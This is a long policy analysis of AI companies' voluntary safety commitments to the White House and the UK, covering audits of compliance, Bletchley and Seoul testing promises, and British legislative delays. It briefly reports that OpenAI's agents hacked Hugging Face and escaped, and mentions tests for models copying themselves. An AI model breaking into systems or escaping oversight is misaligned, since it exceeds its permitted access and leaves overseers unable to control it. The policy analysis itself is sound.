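The most thorough check on the commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford. The paper divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage in the text, and scores all sixteen signatories on each one, for a total of 480 decisions. It counts only what the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

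One indicator covered the seventh commitment, in which the companies promised "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse and harm. The researchers gave a point if a company identified such a team and published evidence that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team and its work but gave no clear evidence of the team's power, so it scored zero. Apple scored zero for similar reasons. Google and Inflection earned the point because their safety assessments were part of the process for launching a model and their teams could use a full range of tools to block malicious users. It is doubtful that Inflection's team still worked that way, because Suleyman and most of the staff had moved to Microsoft in March 2024.

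The average score was 53.3% according to the article's results, but 52% according to the abstract on the journal's website. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 44.6%. The later group had two months less to publish, but both groups had at least fifteen months, so timing hardly explains the 24-point gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. This is plausible because the White House negotiated the text with the first seven companies, then offered much the same text to firms such as Palantir and Scale AI, which do not mainly build frontier models. Inflection was an exception, since it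 signed in July but scored only 36.7%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. The article's results section gives an average of 22.9%, but if eleven companies scored zero and none scored more than two-thirds, the average could be at most 21%. Scoring on this commitment was strict. Cohere had published that only authorized employees could access its cloud infrastructure, but it got no credit because securing infrastructure is not the same as securing weights.

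The results on testing are more worrying, because only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of testing for every kind of risk named in the first commitment. They were also the only companies to earn the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements with the AI Safety Institute. All sixteen companies earned a point for taking part in an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the institute.

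A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had promised to publish information only in the sixth commitment, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights. The eleven companies that scored zero on weight security may have neglected it or kept their measures private. Officials could not have determined from public documents whether they had kept that promise.

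A high score can also mislead. The researchers gave companies credit for positive steps even when their other actions worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Four of Cohere's thirteen points were for watermarking audio and images, which its flagship models do not produce. Without those four indicators, its score would fall from 43% to 35%.

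The scores also measure whether a company did something, with little regard for how well it did it. OpenAI earned every point for testing, but a whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had rushed the tests of GPT-4o into a single week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Transformer reported the whistleblower's account in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the announcement. In 2024 senators wrote to OpenAI demanding proof that it was keeping its safety promises.

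Two assessors could read the same commitment in opposite ways. OpenAI earned both points for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. But Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that OpenAI's reward program excluded problems with its models, which the commitment was supposed to cover. He also said the commitment's wording was so vague that a program with many exclusions "arguably complies". OpenAI may have widened its program between his assessment and the end of 2024, but the vague wording is enough to explain the disagreement.

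Stein-Perlman also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking skills, which might be a precursor to self-copying. This reply comes close to admitting a broken promise, though Meta could have answered that the promise did not apply to its models as long as they were no more powerful than the best models of July 2023.

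Wang and colleagues also rejected claims of compliance from Meta and Salesforce. Meta said it had kept the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, and Salesforce cited a reward program that did not specify that it covered AI systems. The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken, but noted that this does not prove the company has met them.

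### The case for the commitments

Several supporters of the commitments told Transformer in 2024 that the pledges were a good first step because companies could adopt them faster than Congress could legislate, and policymakers could see possible policies in action before making them binding. Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice president for public policy, called the commitments a foundation for work with governments around the world. Kellogg lobbies for a signatory and so has an interest in praising the commitments, but Wang and colleagues also acknowledged that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and use the same approach in several countries.

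Speed is a strong argument for the voluntary commitments. The White House announced them eleven weeks after the first meeting, whereas the Blumenthal-Hawley licensing plan had still not become law three years later. If the White House had refused anything short of a statute, it would very likely have got nothing.

Some evidence also supports the prototype argument. The executive order required reports on testing and weight security, both of which the July commitments had covered. When the White House obtained promises in 2024 to combat sexual abuse imagery, it gave different companies different obligations, which Wang and colleagues consider an improvement on the uniform list of 2023.

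The commitments are useful as a prototype only if someone measures how they perform. The White House set up no way to monitor them, and the researchers could not tell from their audit whether signing had changed what any company did. OpenAI was red-teaming its models before July 2023, as Altman had told the Senate, so the points it received for testing may reflect what it was already doing. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments on what they did about each one. The White House could have asked for these reports in 2023 with little burden on anyone.

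In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047 used voluntary promises to argue against the kind of rules those promises were supposed to prepare for.

After Trump and six companies signed a similar accord in September 2026, Buchanan, who had worked on the 2023 text, told Sanger, "We recognised in 2023 that voluntary pledges alone would not be enough." He said this was why Biden had followed up with the order. Like any official looking back, Buchanan has an interest in seeming to have foreseen the problem, and he has since consulted for Anthropic and other firms. But the White House announced the coming order on the same day as the commitments, which supports his account. He now thinks the federal government will need to act again because AI has advanced so quickly.

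## Britain's decision not to legislate

The British government decided against an AI statute before it had any safety promises from the companies. On March 29, 2023, seven weeks before Altman testified to the Senate, ministers published a policy white paper that left AI to existing regulators. Britain still had no law on frontier models two prime ministers and a change of governing party later. The companies' later assurances may have helped keep the policy in place.

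### The white paper of March 2023

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) sets out five principles for the whole economy. AI systems should be safe and secure, open enough for people to understand how they work, and fair. Someone should be accountable for what the systems do, and people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

Existing regulators would apply the principles in their own fields. Ministers did not create a new AI regulator, and they chose not to give the principles legal force at first.

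Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, wrote in the white paper's foreword that legislating too early would risk "placing undue burdens on businesses". Ministers also argued that rigid requirements would make it harder to respond to new technology. They preferred to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because a chatbot that summarizes an article poses very different risks from one that gives medical advice. In *Government white paper proposes five principles for AI development and use* (2023), the law firm Mishcon de Reya chose one line as the best summary of the white paper: "rushed attempts to regulate AI too early would risk stifling innovation".

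None of these reasons depends on how carefully any company tests its models. Industry influenced the policy through more ordinary feedback. Ministers reported that businesses had praised their approach as pragmatic and complained that the existing patchwork of rules caused uncertainty.

Ministers expected to pass one law, when parliamentary time allowed, requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, unless monitoring showed that the framework worked without such a duty. The duty would have applied to regulators, not to AI companies.

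### The Downing Street meeting

On May 24, 2023, Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Sunak had published his policy in a white paper eight weeks earlier, so the meeting cannot have caused it. But the public consultation on the white paper ran until June, so he could still have changed course without embarrassment when he met the executives.

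The joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) contains almost no commitments that the companies could break. Sunak and the executives discussed "voluntary actions that labs are considering to manage the risks", but the statement does not list these actions or commit the labs to taking them. The executives agreed to help the government keep its approach in step with the technology, and to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million. They did not promise to test a model, delay a release or report an accident. The White House commitments of July 2023 were loosely worded, but they at least specified external testing.

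Two days later Sunak met Sundar Pichai of Google. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023), they talked about having the right "regulatory guardrails" while driving innovation, and agreed to stay in touch.

The May 24 meeting may have made the policy easier to keep. Sunak used the joint statement to defend the white paper, and the heads of three leading laboratories put their names to the statement, which contained no call for stricter rules. Altman had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate eight days earlier. He may have repeated the proposal in Downing Street, but the statement does not mention it.

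In the statement, Sunak did not cite the executives' promises as a reason to avoid legislation, and he was already committed to avoiding it. The companies' cooperation probably had more effect on what he did instead than on his decision not to legislate. In June he announced that the three laboratories would give the government early access to their models, and by October that access had become central to his plans.

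### "Marking their own homework"

On October 26, 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak gave a speech on AI at the Royal Society (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most extreme and unlikely case humanity could lose control of it. He said that only the organizations developing AI were testing its safety, and that even they did not always understand what their models might become capable of. He concluded that "we should not rely on them marking their own homework", pointing out that the companies had an incentive to build the best models fastest and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

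Prime Minister Rishi Sunak nonetheless said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He called this a point of principle, because his government would always presume in favor of innovation, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". He repeated both arguments when reporters questioned him afterwards, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*.

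Sunak's argument that AI was not yet understood well enough to legislate is a good one against detailed safety standards, because in 2023 nobody knew how to measure many of the dangers. It is much weaker against a law requiring companies to share their test results with the government, because such a law would help the government understand those dangers. President Biden imposed a requirement of this kind by executive order four days after Sunak's speech.

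Sunak's own remedy was the AI Safety Institute, which he announced in the speech. In 2026 the institute's annual budget was about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. But without a statute, the institute could examine an unreleased model only if the developer allowed it. Sunak said Britain was so well placed to create the institute because the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models".

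Sunak trusted the companies' promise to let the government check whether their models were safe, although he refused to take their word that the models were safe. This is the clearest sign of reliance on company assurances during his time as prime minister. His reliance was only partial, because his general objections to early regulation did not depend on that promise.

### The conditions of February 2024

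On February 6, 2024, the Conservative government replied to the consultation and described what might change its mind. Donelan's foreword to the reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), again stressed opportunity, and ministers kept both the five principles and the reliance on existing regulators. But they now admitted that this arrangement suited the most capable models badly. In a passage quoted by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the government wrote that existing rules covered these systems least, even though the systems posed "some of the greatest potential risk".

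Ministers gave two reasons why voluntary commitments alone would not suffice, according to *What is in store for UK AI*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. Regulators usually act when someone puts a system to use, but the greater danger may arise earlier, when a developer builds the underlying model. A hospital or bank that buys the model may also be unable to find a flaw in it, let alone fix it.

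Ministers thought countries would want binding measures if AI capabilities kept growing exponentially and voluntary measures were "deemed incommensurate to the risk", Computer Weekly reported. They said this could well happen. But they would legislate only when "confident that it's the right thing to do", a phrase highlighted in Mayer Brown's *UK Government Response to AI Regulation Consultation* (2024). They would also first have to lose confidence that companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and find that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk.

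Under that last test, the government will not legislate until it loses confidence in voluntary measures, so its restraint openly depends on its trust in the companies.

The tests were also vague. Ministers did not say how capable a model would have to be, or how many companies would have to break their word, before the government would act. They set no date for binding rules, and their only deadline was for an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of 2024, according to Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*. It also noted that any rules would cover only a very small number of organizations. Microsoft was likely to be one of them, yet its vice president Hugh Milward welcomed the response in the government's press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*.

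Parliamentary committees were less satisfied. In August 2023 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged Sunak to include a narrow AI bill in that autumn's legislative program, but he did not. In February 2024, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials who are supposed to oversee it. The peers thought the government's view of AI safety was too narrow, and they wanted more attention to economic opportunities and near-term harms.

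According to Travers Smith's *The UK's approach to AI regulation*, the same Lords report found that several regulators, including the competition authority and Ofcom, which oversees communications, had no staff dedicated to AI governance. Ministers had cited the expertise of existing regulators to justify the white paper's plan to do without a new one.

### Labour's postponed bill

Sunak lost the July 2024 general election before the promised update was due. Labour had campaigned on a promise of "binding regulation" for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Keir Starmer's new government weakened this commitment in that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned bills. Ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of such models, but they did not list an AI bill. In November, Peter Kyle, the technology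 secretary, said that a law would follow within a year and make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding.

The government did not introduce the bill. In February 2025 the Guardian, citing Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed it because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the newspaper reported a longer delay so that Kyle could prepare a broader bill that also covered copyright.

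Neither reason involves an assurance about safety. A minister who delays a bill to please Washington may still think the companies' safeguards are poor. The wish for a broader bill may have been sincere, but it meant delaying a rule for a handful of developers until the end of a bitter dispute between technology companies and the creative industries. Kyle could have dealt with the rule and the dispute separately.

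The government's published lists of ministers' meetings show that Kyle dined with Altman in March and April 2025. That July he signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that created no legal duties. Under it, the company would explore investment in Britain, help bring AI into public services and share technical information with AISI.

It looks bad for a minister to grow closer to a company while postponing a law that would bind it, but the first reported delay came before either dinner. The lists also give only a few words on the purpose of a meeting, so they cannot show whether Altman argued against the bill or offered his company's safeguards as a substitute for it.

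Ministers went on to emphasize growth. In December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent member of Parliament, secured a Commons debate on AI safety. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, began the substance of his reply with new investment and "AI growth zones", though he was answering another member's question about growth (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025). In a Lords debate on January 8, 2026, a speaker who praised the Conservatives' record complained that the government's delay left companies "in a state of flux" while they had to prepare for possibly "heavy-handed measures" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

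In April 2026 Narayan answered a written question about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. He said that "the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" and that AISI's role was to build up evidence for ministers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the question was about the small minority of systems that are most dangerous. The Conservatives had conceded two years earlier that regulating at the point of use might fail for the most capable systems, and Labour had won an election on a promise to deal with those systems.

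### Pressure from Parliament in 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, the same month OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. On September 4, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan, whom Burnham had just promoted to attend Cabinet. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the committee asked for an update and raised the escape of OpenAI's agents first.

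Three days later the government published an update on its AI policy that listed no bill on frontier models. On September 14 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. More than 70 members of both houses then asked Burnham to go further and back Labour member Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

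*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. In a speech on October 12, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, said the speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

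Later that month, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers had proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. According to Smith, the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passed it in that form, ministers would no longer need the companies' permission, which Sunak had depended on.

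The most detailed criticism came on November 18 from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called AISI's work "invaluable" but stressed that the institute was not a regulator. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that AISI would see a model before release, that a company would disclose an incident, or that anyone would act when AISI and a company disagreed about a model's safety. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that AISI had already temporarily lost access to American models in 2026, when the Trump administration blocked testing by foreign bodies.

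The committee counted ten gaps in British safeguards. Ministers had no statutory right of access to models and no power to stop a dangerous deployment. Developers had no duty to report incidents or to produce evidence of safety before release, and whistleblowers had too little protection. Its recommendations included targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention.

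They also acknowledged that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction, which is a serious difficulty for any British law. This is a better argument for delay than Sunak's argument from ignorance. But a country can set conditions for companies that sell to its citizens, as the EU has done. The October clause suggests that ministers no longer considered foreign headquarters a decisive obstacle.

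Byrne questioned Burnham on November 30 at the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees examine the prime minister. *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (Liaison Committee, 2026) records that Burnham quoted a letter he had just received from AISI. Its officials believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute and proposed four principles: human control, openness from developers about risks, independent verification, and AI that serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

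Byrne asked whether the companies would accept this, and complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to the leading laboratories and that some people there had told him "intervention is needed" (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). On the same day, Amodei published an outline for legislation that would let governments block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

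Executives who had discussed voluntary actions with Sunak in 2023 were now asking the government to intervene. Burnham agreed with them in principle but did not announce a frontier AI bill. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but his office described it as a law for essential services, data centers and IT providers, and did not mention any power over AI developers. It is hard to attribute this restraint to executives' assurances, since the executives were telling him they were worried.

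Burnham planned to act mainly at the international level. AISI would publish proposed standards before the G20 group of large economies met in Miami, and Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at a summit in November 2027.

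## The Bletchley Park promise of testing before release

In November 2023, UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that the leading AI developers had agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. Neither his government nor the companies published a signed text. Within six months, Politico reported that three of four major developers had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to their models before release. Close observers then disagreed about whether the companies had broken a promise or never made one.

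### What Sunak announced

Sunak first announced the companies' commitment on June 12, 2023, less than three weeks after he had met the heads of three laboratories in Downing Street. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes", to help the government build better evaluations and understand the technology. "Early" suggests access before public release, but "priority" could mean generous use of a model already on sale. Sunak did not say that a company would wait for the results before releasing a model. Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government* noted that it was unclear what the companies would share.

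Sunak went much further when he closed the Bletchley summit on November 2. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said governments and AI companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together to test new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. He said AISI would aim to be ready for the next generation of models, which he expected companies to deploy in 2024.

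Sunak told reporters that Britain would probably need binding requirements one day, but that now was the time to move quickly without laws, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023). News reports described his agreement with the companies differently. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding, while Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called it non-binding and said that the companies had "signed on".

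### What the official summary contains

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on the session, is much weaker than Sunak's speech. It names Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and reports that they and the governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. It states that developers have a responsibility to design and conduct safety tests, but it contains no promise by any company to give AISI a model and sets no minimum period for testing.

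Governments recognized that they had a growing role in making sure outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", both before and after deployment. Most of the companies attending were American. Read literally, this left the United States government to arrange the evaluation of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, while Britain's share was mainly Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The statement also preserved other governments' right to protect their own citizens from models deployed in their countries, but that clause contained no promise by the companies.

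The executives' words were just as cautious. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* includes comments from seven of them, none of whom mentioned access to an unreleased model. Altman looked forward to working with the institute, Amodei to "partnering closely", and Adam Selipsky of Amazon Web Services said his company was committed to collaborating with governments. But Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, who was also present, said in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful "without more accountability".

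### Clifford's evidence to Parliament

The best evidence that the companies did promise something comes from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped prepare the summit as Sunak's representative. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), taken on November 8, six days after the summit, he told members of Parliament that nine companies had agreed to work with governments, including national security bodies, to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. He counted the seven companies that had made the first White House commitments, plus Mistral and xAI.

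Clifford thought the companies could not do this testing by themselves because they did not know enough about the most serious cyber and biological threats. He also saw competition as a problem. OpenAI had no serious rival when it tested GPT-4, but he expected it to face heavy commercial pressure to release the next version early, because every month of testing would keep the product from customers.

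He also said that AISI would test a model in the form the public would receive. If a company planned to offer only a chatbot, AISI would use the chatbot. If customers could fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on specialized data, AISI needed to test it that way too. If the developer was going to publish the whole model, AISI needed the whole model. It had not asked for the weights of closed models. Under the access agreements, the companies would not use AISI's inputs in any future version of a model.

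Dawn Butler, a Labour member, asked whether the developers had agreed to full access. Clifford replied that the statement from the summit's second day showed that they would provide access "consistent with pre-deployment testing" for extreme national security risks. The published statement does not show this. He may have been describing what the companies said at the summit, or reading more into the text than it contains.

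He said the companies had entered the agreement in good faith but could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Even the three laboratories that Sunak had named in June were still negotiating the detailed terms, which were complicated by commercial secrets, intellectual property and security, so they had not settled what their commitment required when Sunak announced it.

Clifford has since gone to work for Anthropic, one of the three. In a September 2026 letter to Narayan, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the same committee, objected that Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role there while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research (House of Commons). Her complaint about ARIA is fair, but it does little to discredit his 2023 evidence, which later proved inconvenient for Anthropic.

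### Politico's report of April 2024

In late April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given AISI access before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to a summary by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving AISI time to test it first. OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models and could, in principle, still have let AISI test them before release.

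| Company | Sunak's announcement, June 2023 | Chair's statement, November 2023 | Access for AISI before release, as reported in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Early or priority access | Named | Yes |
| OpenAI | Early or priority access | Named | No |
| Anthropic | Early or priority access | Named | No |
| Meta | Not mentioned | Named | No |
| Amazon Web Services, Inflection, Microsoft, Mistral, xAI | Not mentioned | Named | Not among the four companies reported on |

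Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". He said Anthropic was working with AISI on how governments might do it. Clifford's account of the negotiations suggests the difficulty was real, and AISI was less than six months old. But Google DeepMind had managed pre-deployment testing, so it was possible, at least for a company based in the same city as the institute.

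Meta's spokesperson argued instead that Meta was an American company and should have to comply only with American rules. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, said that companies could not meet separate demands in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. This position fits the chair's statement, which referred to models developed within each country, but is hard to reconcile with Sunak's claim that the companies at Bletchley had agreed to deepen Britain's own access.

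Testing before release was especially important for Meta because it publishes the weights of its Llama models. Once people have downloaded them, no one can recall a version that turns out to be dangerous, so a government that tests the model after release can only report what it finds.

Other people at the companies worried that sharing models might leak their intellectual property or slow their releases. Clifford had predicted the second problem five months earlier.

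The finding was not entirely certain. A participant in an online discussion claimed to have heard privately, from people at AISI and at one of the laboratories, that Politico was badly wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early. The participant named nobody and the claim was secondhand, but such an error would be difficult to correct because of the secrecy about unreleased models.

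In May 2024, the Commons science committee said it was concerned by suggestions that AISI had been unable to test unreleased models, and that this would undermine the institute's mission if true (Computer Weekly). The committee noted in its announcement that such tests were supposed to be a major focus of AISI's work (WiredGov). It asked ministers to confirm which models the institute had tested and to name any developer that had refused. That summer, American senators asked OpenAI about access for their own government.

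### Whether anyone broke a promise

The Center for AI Safety concluded from Politico's report that nobody should trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Readers of its newsletter objected that they had never seen a good source for the Bletchley Park commitment. One suspected that the "agreement" was only the chair's statement, which contained no specific commitments.

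One of the newsletter's writers defended it by arguing that the companies would surely have said so if they had agreed to nothing. Sunak had announced an agreement, a government press release had repeated the claim, and the companies had not disputed it when Politico asked them for comment. The writer thought the companies had probably made some kind of verbal or handshake agreement and violated its spirit. But he conceded that it would be wrong to accuse them of breaking specific written commitments, and he revised the newsletter's opening paragraph to make the evidence clearer.

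The companies' silence is weak evidence of a promise, because a company negotiating access terms with AISI would have been reluctant to contradict the prime minister in public. Sunak also had an obvious interest in presenting his summit as a success. Accounts differed on who had promised. Sunak named three companies in June, Clifford counted nine in November, and a news story quoted in the discussion gave the number as eight. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* put the number that had agreed to open their models at four. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* avoided the question by saying that three developers had failed to provide the access "requested".

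Another participant argued that the companies were at fault even if they had promised nothing, because they must have known that people in government believed they had. Someone replied that nobody can be expected to rebut every false rumor. That is true of rumors, but this belief came from a head of government at an event the companies attended, and they could easily have drafted a short clarification.

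The case against OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore stronger than the case against Meta. Sunak publicly said the first two had committed to early or priority access, and Clark's answer reads like an explanation for a delay. For Meta, the evidence of a promise is the word of Sunak and Clifford, and the one official text on the session is evidence against it. When governments met again in May 2024, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) cited the chair's statement as the outcome of the Bletchley testing session.

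Ministers behaved as though they had a firm promise. After the King's Speech of November 2023 omitted an AI bill, a committee asked Donelan whether to expect one during that session of Parliament. She said no, and described what the government was doing instead, including the "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing" (UK Parliament). Her government had other reasons for not legislating, but by citing the agreement in her answer, she treated it as at least a partial substitute for a bill.

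Sunak still believed in the arrangement two years later. Olson (2025) reported in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* that he told her the right thing was "not to regulate", because companies like OpenAI were working well with the researchers in London who tested their models. This was a change from November 2023, when he had expected binding requirements to become necessary.

### What the companies put in writing at Seoul

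Britain and South Korea held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, a few weeks after Politico's report. This time the companies agreed to a published text. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) appeared on May 21 with sixteen signatories, and the government had added more by February 2025. The original sixteen included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. China had not taken part in the testing session at Bletchley because, according to Clifford, its AI companies did not serve customers abroad.

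The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their models throughout development and use, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Before the next summit in France, each would publish a safety framework stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. They also promised to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in their risk assessments.

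This was clearer, since anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. But companies only had to explain what role governments played, so a company that never gave AISI access to an unreleased model could comply with this part of the commitments by saying so. Companies could also withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society, though they were still expected to share more detail with trusted bodies such as governments.

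Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international report on AI safety commissioned at Bletchley, welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough given the problems with access. A spokesperson answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

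### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival models by "meaningful margins". It published no report on safety tests that day. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) called this a breach of earlier commitments, including the 2023 White House pledge to publish reports on major new models.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch on April 3 that the release was experimental. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, a document describing a model and its testing, when the product fully launched. But days earlier, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

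The model card came out 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety. On April 28 Google added a 17-page document, which reported "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them, so readers could not tell whether AISI was one.

That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns against the rapid development of AI, organized the letter, which Nolan (2025) covered in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. They asked Google to say when it would publish safety evaluations of future models, and to count a model as deployed once anyone could use it, even if Google called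 it "experimental". Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared the company to a carmaker that asks the public for feedback when the brakes fail.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was keeping its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. The spokesperson said its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google also told the magazine that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after March 25, though most readers would take the spokesperson's statement to mean that AISI had checked the model before its release. The other testers Google named were Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

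By its own account, Google, the one company Politico had credited with giving early access, did not give it for its most capable model a year later. If Sunak described the Bletchley agreement correctly, Google broke it. Google's timing is easier to defend under the Seoul text, because signatories promised to "publicly report" capabilities and risks but set no deadline, and the letter had to ask for a timeline. The complaint about AISI is harder to answer, because Google had promised to explain whether and how governments were involved in its testing, and it told the public five months late, in reply to a journalist.

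xAI had done worse than Google. When the letter appeared, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said his group had picked Google because DeepMind is in London. Some people who worry about AI risk disliked the letter because they thought much of the danger arises while a company uses a model internally, so even a report published on release day is late. Others replied that a late report was worrying mainly because it suggested the company had not tested the model thoroughly before release.

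Google appears to have handled its next major model, Gemini 3, differently. In a written question in January 2026, a member of Parliament stated that the company had given AISI access to the model before deployment, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government gave no "running commentary" on which models it could test, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament).

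### How access works now

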